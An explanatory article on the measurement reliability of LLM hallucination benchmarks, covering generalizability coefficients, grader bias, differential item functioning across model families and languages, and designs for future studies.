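*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* reports both coefficients for hallucination itself, using a test named Whiteboard. In the study, 79 models answered the same 80 prompts once each, and the reliability analysis covers the 58 models with a score on every prompt. The prompts ask for creative work within stated limits, such as a story that respects a fact sheet or a plan that uses only the listed tools. A fixed program, rather than a language model, scores how much of each response lacks support. In one story, a character infers from the weight of some coins that they came from a particular spice stall. The program counts this inference as a hallucination because nothing on the fact sheet supports it.

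The scores mostly measure faithfulness to a supplied text, though they also reflect some failures to follow instructions, such as writing text before the required output. They do not measure recall of facts from memory, so the coefficients do not apply to tests like SimpleQA.

For hallucination, G is 0.765 and Φ is 0.663. For imagination, which the program scores on the same responses, they are 0.567 and 0.248. The paper also reports that items account for 74.5% of the variance and models for 0.41%, but these shares are for the imagination scores, since putting them into the two formulas with n = 80 gives the imagination values of G and Φ.

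The corresponding split for hallucination follows from its own two coefficients. The calculation below is not in the paper. Set the model variance to 1. A G of 0.765 at 80 items then requires σ²_r = 80 × (1/0.765 − 1) = 24.6. A Φ of 0.663 requires σ²_i + σ²_r = 80 × (1/0.663 − 1) = 40.7, which leaves 16.1 for items. The total is 41.7, so for the score on a single item:

- models account for about 2.4% of the variance;
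- items account for about 39%;
- the remainder accounts for about 59%.

A share of 2.4% sounds negligible, but it describes one answer to one prompt. Averaging over 80 prompts shrinks the other two components and leaves the model's share untouched, so that models account for 66% of the variance in the average (this is the meaning of Φ). The same components give projections for other test lengths:

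| Items | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 160 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

G would reach 0.8, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, with about 98 items, and Φ would reach it with about 163. These projections assume that the extra items resemble the existing ones.

G also approximates the expected correlation between the models' scores on two separate sets of 80 prompts. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.765 means that about 22% of all pairs of models would switch order on the second set. Whiteboard can therefore distinguish models that are far apart, but it can't reliably distinguish models ranked next to each other.

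Both coefficients depend on the models as well as the test. A sample that mixes very good and very bad models has a large σ²_m, which raises G. If the models on a leaderboard were only half as spread out as these 58 and everything else stayed the same, G at 80 items would fall to about 0.45. A reliability figure from a broad sample can therefore greatly overstate how reliable a comparison of the five best models would be.

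### Fresh questions and second runs

Psychologists check reliability by giving people the same test twice (test-retest) or two tests built in the same way (parallel forms). Hallucination studies have used parts of both designs. Bang and colleagues found a stable ranking with fresh questions, and Li and colleagues found correlations above 0.98 between random halves of TruthfulQA. The expected correlation between two Whiteboard forms is lower, at 0.77, but test length explains much of the difference. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so each half has about 400, and Whiteboard's projected correlation with 400 items per form is 0.94.

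Whiteboard also included something close to a retest, running 43 of the models at two temperatures, 0.85 and 0, on the same 73 to 80 prompts per model. Temperature sets how much randomness enters the choice of words, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable next word. The hallucination rankings at the two temperatures correlated at 0.877, while the imagination rankings correlated at only 0.585.

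If the 59% remainder were all chance, a second run on the same prompts would agree with the first no better than a run on fresh prompts, at about 0.77. The actual figure of 0.877 suggests that roughly half of the remainder consists of lasting differences between models in which prompts make them hallucinate. This estimate is rough because the 43 models may differ from the 58 used to calculate the coefficients, and because changing the temperature can itself reorder models. If it is about right, asking each question many times would remove only about half of the remainder, and averaging out the rest would require new prompts.

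### Changing the whole instrument

Whiteboard calculates its coefficients on the assumption that new items come from the same eight kinds of task. A general tendency to hallucinate should also appear on other kinds of test. The closest studies that compare different kinds of test are about safety and preferences.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treated four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model) as samples from larger pools. The composite safety score had a G of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the index could be useless or very good. Differences in how well models did from one benchmark to another made up about 58.8% of the random variance. A study of one benchmark cannot detect this kind of variance.

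Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, varied the prompt format while holding the models and subject matter fixed. Hung measured eight models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, human oversight or repetitive work, using five prompt formats five times each per model. In one format, for example, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it stated a rate of exchange between them.

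Three models gave too few usable answers, so the variance analysis covers five. It examines each model's profile, meaning the outcomes the model favored more than other models did. In these profiles, 12.4% of the variance was consistent across formats and 87.6% changed with the format. Unequal precision in the five formats could make stable profiles appear to change, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which the format had no effect. In these simulations, the share of variance that appeared to change with the format averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

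Repeating the questions did little to help:

| Design | G |
|---|---|
| 1 format, 1 repeat | 0.051 |
| 5 formats, 5 repeats | 0.348 |
| 5 formats, 10 repeats | 0.378 |
| 10 formats, 5 repeats | 0.516 |

Reaching a G of 0.8 would take about 38 formats. Similarly designed formats agreed, sometimes almost perfectly (0.99), while formats of different designs could be unrelated or negatively correlated (−0.29). A researcher who tried only two similar formats would have concluded that the preferences were highly stable. The average also hides large differences between outcomes, with a G of 0.894 for human oversight and zero for four others, including the deletion of a model's weights.

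These percentages should not be applied to hallucination. Preferences have no correct answers, and Hung standardized the scores, which removed the overall differences in level between models that a hallucination ranking compares. The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only five models. The same design can still be used to study hallucination. The same facts could appear as short questions, multiple-choice questions and requests for a paragraph, with every model answering in every format. If the models kept the same order across formats, the ranking would not be specific to one format. The model-by-format component would measure any disagreement between formats.

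Missing answers would need careful handling, as they did in Hung's study, where 92.3% of answers were usable in one format and 71.9% in another. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the time and was left out of the variance analysis. A hallucination study that kept only models with complete answers could likewise lose its most cautious models, and with them part of the variation it was meant to measure.

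### Stable averages and unstable answers

The overall index of Jackson and colleagues barely changed over ten repeats, but the models' individual answers may still have varied. Suppose a model takes 1,000 questions and, on 100 of them, hallucinates at random half the time. Its overall hallucination rate would then vary between runs with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently models answer correctly, which such averages do not show. The Google DeepMind benchmark has 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into families of four close variants. The top five of 18 models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. The same five answered correctly on every repeat of every variant in an average of 85.8% of families (range 80.5–92.4%). OpenAI's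 GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

Even with only two tries each, four variants produce eight answers. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all eight right only 78% of the time. The leading models did better than that, so their errors must cluster in certain families. This fits the Whiteboard estimate that part of the remainder is lasting weakness on particular items.

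The exam is a limited measure of hallucination. Image perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and misreading a picture is a different failure from inventing a fact. Kelly and colleagues also kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, so the scores would probably be higher on easy tasks in general.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its chatbot benchmark, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Staff checked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, with consistency as one of five criteria. Many answers were accurate, and staff found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases. More of the weaknesses described in the report concern content, such as presenting old policies as current or applying one UK nation's rules to all four.

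A model that repeats an outdated figure every day is consistent, so stability over time is no evidence of accuracy. A change between Sunday and Monday could come from chance, an unannounced update to the model, or different web pages in the chatbot's search results. Testers can separate these causes only if they ask each question several times a day and record the model version and the sources it used. Twenty-two questions are also far too few to rank models, since G would be about 0.47 on a test as noisy as Whiteboard.

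Some developers and leaderboards calculate their margins of error from repeated runs of the same items. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalyzed one such leaderboard, for AI agents that work through the command line. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. After Messing added the variation between tasks and between the software harnesses around the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Margins based only on reruns are therefore a lower limit on the uncertainty, and the same would hold for a hallucination leaderboard that reran one fixed set of questions.

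### Errors by the grader

Many tests with free-text answers use another language model as an automatic judge. Messing measured how much the choice of judge matters in AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 responses from four models. Three judges rated each response under five wordings of the grading prompt, with repeats. The main contributions to the variance of the average safety score were:

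| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Wording of the prompt on its own | Under 0.5% |
| Repeats | Under 0.5% |

About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the judges disagreed mainly over the few borderline cases. These shares are not comparable to Whiteboard's 2.4% for models, because they describe the uncertainty of one overall average, whereas Whiteboard's figure describes differences between models on a single item.

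With a single judge, collecting more data can make the stated margin of error less trustworthy. Messing showed this with 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With 2,000 pairs, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around that one judge's results. On the safety benchmark, using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Eight repeats and two more wordings would have cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

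The variance divides differently on tests with an answer key. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with no judge, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%. Short factual questions with one right answer are probably closer to MMLU, and long biographies or summaries closer to the safety ratings. Scoring with an answer key still involves choices. Messing had excluded a fifth MMLU prompt because it did not ask for a letter and many replies ran on until they were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%. A hallucination test also needs a rule for responses that break off before reaching an answer.

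Favoritism in a judge is more dangerous than equal strictness with every model, which changes the level of the scores but usually not the order. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, summarizes earlier findings that automatic judges prefer longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own output. It also cites evidence that verdicts can differ between identical calls even at temperature 0.

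Suppose model A hallucinates in 15% of its answers and model B in 20%. A judge that misses 10% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers would report rates of about 18% and 22%. The gap shrinks a little, but the order is still right. If the judge comes from B's developer and misses 40% of B's hallucinations, B's reported rate falls to 16%, and B appears to hallucinate less than A. Adding more questions would not correct this, because the judge would keep missing B's hallucinations at the same rate.

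Fixed scoring programs avoid this favoritism but make errors of their own, as in Cacioli's study. Whiteboard's hallucination scores correlated at 0.63 with the ratings of a person whose judgments were not used to set up the program, both for single responses and for model averages. Two human raters' scores correlated at 0.76, so the program agreed with a person somewhat less than the two people agreed with each other. A steady bias in the program toward a certain writing style would even raise G, because G treats any consistent difference between models as signal.

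Using several judges helps if their errors differ. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compared seven language models' scores for the same texts, treats the benefit of averaging as something to measure in each case. Messing's analysis does not include a term for judges that favor particular models. Estimating one requires at least two judges to grade every model's answers. Human labels for a sample of each model's answers would then show which judge is wrong, and for which models.

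## Whether the same items work alike across model families

A judge that overlooks one developer's hallucinations distorts comparisons between model families, and a question can too. For example, a question about a recent event may make a family with older training data hallucinate more often than another family with the same general tendency. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when two groups with the same level of a trait tend to respond differently to an item.

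An item has DIF only if models with the same trait level, θ, have different error rates depending on their family. Families can differ in their overall error rates without DIF. For example, models with a low θ might get an item wrong 30% of the time and models with a high θ 60% of the time, whatever their family. If three-quarters of family A's models have a high θ and only a quarter of family B's do, A will be wrong 52.5% of the time and B 37.5%. The whole gap comes from a real difference in the trait, so the item has no DIF.

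### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

In the two-parameter model, DIF means that an item needs different parameters for different families. For family F, the probability of a hallucination becomes

P = σ(a_F(θ − b_F)).

Differential item functioning (DIF) is uniform if only the item's difficulty, b, differs between families. For example, an item might have discrimination a = 1 in both families, but b = 0 in family A and b = 1 in family B. At θ = 0, A's models would hallucinate on this item 50% of the time and B's 27%. At θ = 1, the figures would be 73% and 50%. A's odds of hallucinating on it are 2.7 times B's at every level of the trait, θ.

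DIF is non-uniform if the discrimination, a, differs between families, because which family hallucinates more on the item then depends on the trait level, θ. If b = 0.5 in both families but a = 2 in A and a = 0.5 in B, A's models hallucinate less often than B's at θ = 0 (27% against 44%) and more often at θ = 1 (73% against 56%).

### A Mantel-Haenszel test on one item

The Mantel-Haenszel test looks for uniform DIF without fitting an item response model. It comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to compare groups of patients with similar ages or risks. For a hallucination item, the analyst sorts models into strata with similar θ and compares the families within each stratum. In this invented example, each family has 100 models in each of two strata:

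| Stratum | A wrong | A not wrong | B wrong | B not wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower θ | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 2.67 |
| Higher θ | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 2.33 |

The common odds ratio combines the two strata, dividing each product by the 200 models in the stratum:

(40 × 80/200 + 70 × 50/200) / (60 × 20/200 + 30 × 50/200) = 33.5/13.5 = 2.48.

Among models matched on the trait, A's odds of a wrong answer are about two and a half times B's. Test publishers often convert this ratio to the delta scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives −2.1, where the minus sign means that A does worse. Educational Testing Service, an American test publisher, classes an effect as large if its size is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. This effect is large by that rule, since its standard error is about 0.5.

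The result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the families behaved alike, we would expect 90 wrong answers from family A, but it gave 110 (p is about 0.00004). With only 20 models per family in each stratum and the same percentages, the odds ratio would still be 2.48, but p would be 0.10. Few hallucination studies include even that many models from each family. On long tests, a 5% significance threshold would also flag about 50 of 1,000 sound items by chance.

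The test can also miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose that in the higher stratum A is wrong 50 times and B 70 times, with the lower stratum unchanged. The families then differ by 20 points in both strata, but the two differences cancel out and the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

### What each level of invariance allows

DIF concerns single items, while measurement invariance concerns the whole test. *Position* gives the formal definition: once we know a respondent's trait level, learning which group the respondent belongs to must not change the probability of any answers. Researchers usually check this with a factor model, in which

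item score = intercept + loading × trait + error.

They fit the model to both groups and then require more and more of its parameters to be equal. Each level of invariance allows a further kind of comparison:

| Level | What is equal across families | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which trait | The structure of the trait |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the trait relates to other variables |
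| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The families' average trait levels |

Unequal loadings correspond to non-uniform differential item functioning (DIF), and unequal intercepts with equal loadings correspond to uniform DIF. Testing whether extra training lowers the tendency to hallucinate by the same amount in Llama and Qwen models requires metric invariance. Claiming that Llama models hallucinate more than Qwen models on average requires scalar invariance, which is harder to satisfy. A leaderboard that ranks model families also requires scalar invariance.

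Equality constraints always worsen the fit somewhat, so researchers need a rule for how much to accept. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy* (2025), a study of conservation messages, accepts a level of invariance if the overall fit is good and three fit indices, including the CFI and RMSEA, each change by no more than 0.01.

Some researchers consider full invariance too strict. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a dispute over an index of emancipative values that survey researchers use to compare countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects strict invariance requirements. Another analysis, however, found that only one component, on attitudes such as those to abortion, was equivalent across countries. A common compromise is partial invariance, in which most items work alike and the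 analyst gives the exceptions separate parameters for each group. This is enough to compare group averages, as long as the analyst has identified the exceptions correctly.

*Position* argues that we cannot assume invariance even between language models. The knowledge test MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so training a model on legal text will raise its score more than training it equally well on chemistry. This is no reason to call the model trained on law more intelligent. A hallucination test with the same mix of questions would likewise favor models trained on legal text.

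### Anchors and the circularity of purification

An analyst needs items free of DIF to match models on θ, but can only find those items by comparing models already matched on θ. The usual solution is purification. The analyst estimates θ from all items, tests each item for DIF, sets aside the flagged ones, estimates θ again from the rest, and retests every item. After several rounds, the remaining items serve as anchors, which put the families on a common scale.

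Purification works best when few items have DIF or when different items favor different families. It can fail badly when most items are biased in the same direction. Suppose 80 of 100 items are biased against family A, causing extra errors equivalent to half a unit of θ, and the other 20 are unbiased. The first estimate of A's θ is about 0.4 too high. The 80 biased items then seem off by only 0.1, while the 20 unbiased ones seem to favor A by 0.4. Purification discards the unbiased items, and A's models appear half a unit more prone to hallucinate than they are.

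More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Adding 0.5 to every θ in family A and to every item's difficulty for that family would leave all predictions unchanged. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the answers alone whether a family hallucinates more or the whole test is harder for it. The analyst needs some other reason to trust the anchors, such as knowledge of how the test questions were chosen.

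### DIF between five model families

The most detailed study of DIF between model families appears to be the one by Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* It covers five capability benchmarks and no hallucination test. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro test knowledge, BIG-Bench Hard mostly tests reasoning, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense. The models belong to the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. Many are variants that outside developers made from a family's published models, so Zheng and Yang grouped models by owner, the account that had uploaded them, and put all of an owner's models in the same half of the sample. They then proceeded as follows:

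1. In one half, they estimated each model's abilities on between 8 and 128 dimensions, without using family labels.
2. For each item, they measured how far each family did better or worse than its abilities predicted. The item's DIF score was the gap between the most and least favored families.
3. Within each subject and difficulty band, they kept the half of the items with the lowest DIF scores, weighted to preserve the band's share of the test. They ran three rounds of purification.
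4. They used these low-DIF items to score models in the other half, and then swapped the halves.

Dropping half the items would reverse some close rankings even if the items had no DIF. Zheng and Yang therefore also scored the models on 1,000 random subsets with the same length, subjects and difficulty bands. They compared pairs of models from different families and owners whose scores on the full benchmark differed by at most one percentage point:

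| Benchmark | Rank correlation (τ) | Close pairs | Reversed by low-DIF items | Reversed by random items | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

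The rank correlation compares the full ranking with the low-DIF ranking, and a value of 1 means the order is the same. Across all pairs of models from different families, only 2.5–4.2% changed places. Broad rankings therefore change little, but a lead of less than one point on MMLU-Pro barely predicts which of two models would lead on the low-DIF items. Even among MMLU-Pro pairs up to five points apart, using the low-DIF items reversed the order of 23.6%, compared with 4.5% for the random items.

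Only part of the difference is specific to comparisons between families. When Zheng and Yang compared close pairs from the same family on the same four benchmarks, low-DIF items still reversed the order of about ten percentage points more pairs than random items did. The gap was another 6.7 to 18.0 points larger for pairs from different families. This check was not part of the original plan, but it suggests that choosing low-DIF items also changes the test in ways unrelated to family. Lower discrimination among the chosen items is not the main reason, since a difference of 14.2 to 24.0 points remained when the random subsets had matching discrimination.

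The DIF was partly reproducible. Zheng and Yang split the owners into two halves and estimated DIF separately in each. Of the fifth of items with the highest DIF in one half, 31.5–38.5% were also in the highest fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. The overlap exceeded chance even for WinoGrande, so an item can have stable DIF without affecting the ranking more than ordinary sampling does.

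No family benefited consistently from the low-DIF scoring. The same Gemma models gained 2.04 points on MMLU and lost 0.51 on HellaSwag. Zheng and Yang also had two language models label 250 high-DIF items and 250 comparable items for ten features, such as factual knowledge, negation and wordplay. No feature met their criteria for explaining the DIF. The study therefore does not support the idea that benchmarks in general favor Qwen, Llama or any of the other families.

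### When the item measures a second ability

An item can favor one model family without being defective. A history question that requires counting the years between two events draws on arithmetic as well as memory. If one family is better at arithmetic, it will do better on this question than another family with the same overall score. A test of historical reasoning might include such questions on purpose, and removing them would leave out part of what the test is supposed to measure.

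Zheng and Yang acknowledge this objection and cite *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. That study is about what benchmarks demand of models, not about differential item functioning (DIF). It rates 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, including 11 for cognitive abilities and five for branches of knowledge. It found that many benchmarks required abilities their designers had not said they were measuring. It also found that model size largely determined the scores for knowledge, while models that reason step by step did better on logic and mathematics. Two model families can therefore have the same total score but different strengths.

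The many dimensions in Zheng and Yang's analysis are meant to account for such differences. If they captured every relevant ability, the remaining gaps between families would be DIF. But the adjustment is probably incomplete, because in five of the ten fits, prediction was best with the largest number of dimensions available, although the selection rule favored a smaller number. The size of the effect also depends on how abilities are estimated. With a different method, the difference from random items fell from 16.9 to 7.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard and from 24.4 to 9.2 on MMLU, though the difference remained significant.

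Zheng and Yang then tried to replace low-DIF items with others that required nearly the same mix of abilities. On MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, such replacements existed for less than 0.3% of the test by scoring weight, so the existing questions are too different from one another to show whether the reversals come from DIF or from unmeasured abilities. The analysis could also miss real DIF. Models from one family resemble each other in many ways, so some of the 128 dimensions may partly represent family membership and absorb the DIF.

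The objection matters even more for hallucination, because a wrong answer depends on both knowledge and willingness to answer. The invented systems X and Y had the same θ in the one-parameter model because both were wrong on 27% of the original questions, but X knew more and answered more often. If one family of models were like X and another like Y, X's family would be wrong on 48% of the harder questions and Y's on 36%. That is an odds ratio of about 1.65 and a delta of −1.2, which counts as moderate DIF. On the easier questions, the DIF would run the other way. The DIF appears because the analyst matched the families on one trait when the answers depended on two, not because any of the questions are flawed.

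### Translated questions

In another kind of DIF study, the same language models answer each question in two languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* did this with 102 models on MGSM, which has school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on Global MMLU, a knowledge test in seven. The study compares languages, not model families, and neither test measures hallucination.

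For anchors, the researchers used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They then compared the difficulty of every other item in each language with its difficulty in English:

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items with significant DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average shift in difficulty | 1.14 units | 1.50 units |

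On the delta scale, the average shifts would be about 2.7 and 3.5, larger than the effect in the Mantel-Haenszel example. Part of this is sampling error, because the study averaged the absolute sizes of the shifts, so random errors in opposite directions did not cancel. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. The choice of anchors is also partly circular, because the researchers used the same answers to pick the most stable items as anchors and to look for unstable ones.

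Discrimination varied more across languages than difficulty did. The languages' rankings of items by difficulty agreed at 0.544 on MGSM in the one-parameter model, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical order), while rankings by discrimination agreed at only 0.185 in the two-parameter model. Within each language, random halves of the models gave similar item parameters, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain all of the variation. Since discrimination plays the role of a loading, these differences are evidence against metric as well as scalar invariance.

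Model rankings were again more stable than the items. When new models were ranked on the more informative half of the questions in one language, chosen with the one-parameter model, the ranking typically correlated at 0.949 with the full MGSM ranking in another language. For Global MMLU the correlation was 0.877. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones might be more consistent across languages.

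*SWORD* (2026) comes closer to hallucination, since it tests whether models reject factual statements that have been altered to make them false. In English, different models tended to judge the same statements correctly. For altered statements in other languages, Llama 3.1 had much less overlap with the other models, especially in Korean and Japanese. This could be differential item functioning (DIF), but the comparison does not match models on ability, and overlap also falls when accuracy falls. For example, if two models are each right on 90% of statements, independently of one another, they will both be right on 82% of the statements that at least one gets right. At 50% accuracy, that figure falls to 33%.

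### Human personality tests on language models

Personality tests show how a comparison can fail at the lowest level of invariance. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 60-item questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. To get varied answers, they asked each model to play 100 different people. In human answers, the items form five groups, one for each major personality trait. None of the models reproduced this structure with any of the prompting methods. When the five-factor model was fitted to their answers, its comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.24 to 0.58, far below the usual threshold of 0.95.

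The human factor structure did not fit any of the language models, so Sühr and colleagues could not go on to test whether loadings and intercepts were equal. Cronbach's alpha, the index of consistency, was still between 0.70 and 0.94, which would normally count as acceptable, so a researcher who checked only reliability would have missed the poor fit. Sühr and colleagues suggest comparing groups of language models, such as Llama and GPT, in future work.

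The failure occurred partly because the models tended to agree with opposite statements, for example that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Meyer and colleagues found the same tendency and ruled out the explanation that language models misread negation. When they removed reversed items containing a negation from a long personality inventory, the correlations between regular and reversed items changed by no more than 0.08.

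Newer models are better at reproducing how questionnaire items group together, but they still fail the test of metric invariance, which requires items to have the same loadings in models as in people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave language models detailed information about real people and had them answer a personality questionnaire as those people would. Gemma-4-31B reproduced the five expected groups of items no matter how much information it was given, and three other models did so with some amounts. But no comparison with the human answers reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings.

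These studies show that a familiar test can produce plausible, reliable scores in a new population even when its items no longer measure the same thing. But they compare language models with people and vary the role a model plays, whereas a hallucination leaderboard compares models with each other, so they are not evidence that hallucination items work differently in Llama and Qwen.

### Where DIF could come from in hallucination tests

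Differences in training data are an obvious source of DIF. Families differ in the date their data end, in their mix of languages and in the private sources their developers have licensed. Rare facts should be especially affected, since Kalai and colleagues link errors to facts that appear only once in the training data, and those facts differ between families. A family trained on little Korean text may invent the results of Korean football matches but rarely invent facts on other topics. The DIF on football questions would then reflect a real gap in knowledge but would be weak evidence about the family's general tendency to hallucinate.

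Abstention policies can have a similar effect. Suppose families A and B both hallucinate on 40% of ordinary questions. On questions about medical doses, A's rate is also 40%, but B's is only 10% because its developer has trained it to decline most of them. If a fifth of the test is about doses, the overall rates are 40% for A and 34% for B. If half the test is about doses, B's rate falls to 25%. The size of B's lead therefore depends on how many dose questions the test includes.

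In the tree that starts with the decision to answer, this policy changes only the threshold for drawing an answer (b₁), not the threshold for getting it right (b₂). A gap in training data mainly changes b₂, although a model that recognizes the gap may also abstain more. An analysis that records only whether each response is wrong would not separate the two causes.

The way question writers choose items is another source of DIF in hallucination tests. To keep a test difficult, they often try draft questions on existing models and keep the ones that cause errors. For SimpleQA, question writers looked at answers from four of OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to replace a question unless at least one answer was wrong. For TruthfulQA, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tried their first questions on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then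 wrote another 380 without trying them on the model.

This kind of selection can create a gap between two equally good models. Suppose models G and H, from different families, each get 300 of 1,000 draft questions wrong, and 150 of these errors are on the same questions. If the finished test contains only the 300 questions that G got wrong, G's error rate on it is 100% and H's is 50%. A newer model from G's family that shares 200 of G's errors will have an error rate of 67%, even if it did no worse than H on the drafts. The real effect is probably smaller, because some of G's errors would be due to chance and related models may not share so many. OpenAI's rule also required only one wrong answer out of four, so it kept questions that most of the four models could answer.

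Purification would be poor at detecting this bias. If a benchmark contains only questions selected because GPT models fail on them, every question is biased in the same direction. The bias then shifts the GPT family's estimated θ, and the items seem to work alike in all families. In TruthfulQA, the 380 untested questions can serve as anchors for the 437 selected ones. If GPT-3 and its close relatives did worse on the selected questions than other models with the same score on the untested ones, selection would be a likely cause. This check is only partial, because Lin and colleagues wrote the untested questions after learning what GPT-3 tended to get wrong.

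### A DIF study of hallucination items

No one appears to have published a study of differential item functioning (DIF) in hallucination items. Zheng and Yang's review of earlier research lists nothing on hallucination, though it includes a comparison of people with chatbots and a Stanford course project on Llama and Qwen models. The project found that choosing items by their DIF changed the gap between the two families on BIG-Bench Hard.

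A suitable study would start with candidate anchor questions that had not been tried on any model. Researchers could write these from facts drawn at random from a reference source, record each fact's date, language and subject, and add unanswerable questions on the same subjects. To measure the effect of selection, they could then build several harder tests from a second pool of questions, each test made up of questions that one model family had failed. If selection causes differential item functioning (DIF), each family should do worst, relative to its anchor score, on the test built from its own errors. The models used to select questions would have to be left out of the scoring, because chance errors would make them look worse than they are.

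Each model would answer the questions twice, once under its normal settings with the option to abstain, and once under an instruction to always give its best answer. The two runs would allow separate estimates of knowledge and willingness to answer. The analyst could then match models on both traits and test each question for differential item functioning (DIF) twice, once in whether models answer it and once in whether their answers are right. Matching on only one trait would make differences in the other look like DIF.

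Getting enough models is the hardest requirement to meet. In the Mantel-Haenszel example, detecting a large effect on one item required far more than 20 models per family in each stratum, and no major developer has released hundreds of independent models. Variants by outside developers can enlarge the open families, but they share much of their training, and closed families such as GPT and Claude have few members. Jiang and colleagues also found that IRT estimates can be unreliable with small or clustered samples. A realistic study would therefore test groups of items, such as all questions about events after a certain date, instead of testing hundreds of items one by one. It would also split the sample in half, keeping each owner's models together as Zheng and Yang did, and check whether DIF found in one half recurs in the other.

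Language models also allow experiments that would be difficult with people. *Position* points out that researchers can change a question and observe the effect on the same model, or give models similar knowledge through further training. If a family does badly on a group of questions because its training data lack the facts, supplying them in the prompt should remove most of the DIF. If the family instead has a policy of declining certain subjects, the DIF should shrink when the instructions require an answer, unless the model still refuses.

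Finally, the study would rank the families on the anchors and on existing tests such as SimpleQA, with random subsets of the same length as a control. If one family's models were still more willing to answer on the anchors than other models with similar knowledge, that would be good evidence that the family is more prone to answer when unsure. If the gap appeared only on questions selected against that family, question selection would be the better explanation.

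## Experiments that change instructions, stakes and confidence

If each model has a stable tendency to hallucinate, the models that hallucinate most should still do so when their instructions change. Researchers can test this by giving the same models the same questions and changing only the prompt, the penalty for an error or the models' confidence. Every model's hallucination rate may change while their ranking stays the same, which is consistent with a trait whose level depends on circumstances. But if the ranking changes, a single number per model cannot describe their tendency to hallucinate.

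An invented example shows how the order can change. Two models know equally much and judge their own chances accurately, and their confidence is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. When an error costs L points, answering pays only if confidence exceeds L/(1 + L). One model follows this rule, while the other ignores the penalty and answers whenever its confidence is above 30%. Their errors, as a share of all questions, would be:

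| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed | Model that follows the rule | Model with a fixed 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.5% | 24.5% |

The rule-following model hallucinates twice as often when errors are free and half as often when they cost a point.

### Facts that appear once in training

In an April 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. They prove that a pretrained model will usually state falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

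The proof starts from a sorting task with equal numbers of valid statements and random false ones. A language model can sort them by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. If V is the number of valid ones, then

error rate when generating text ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ.

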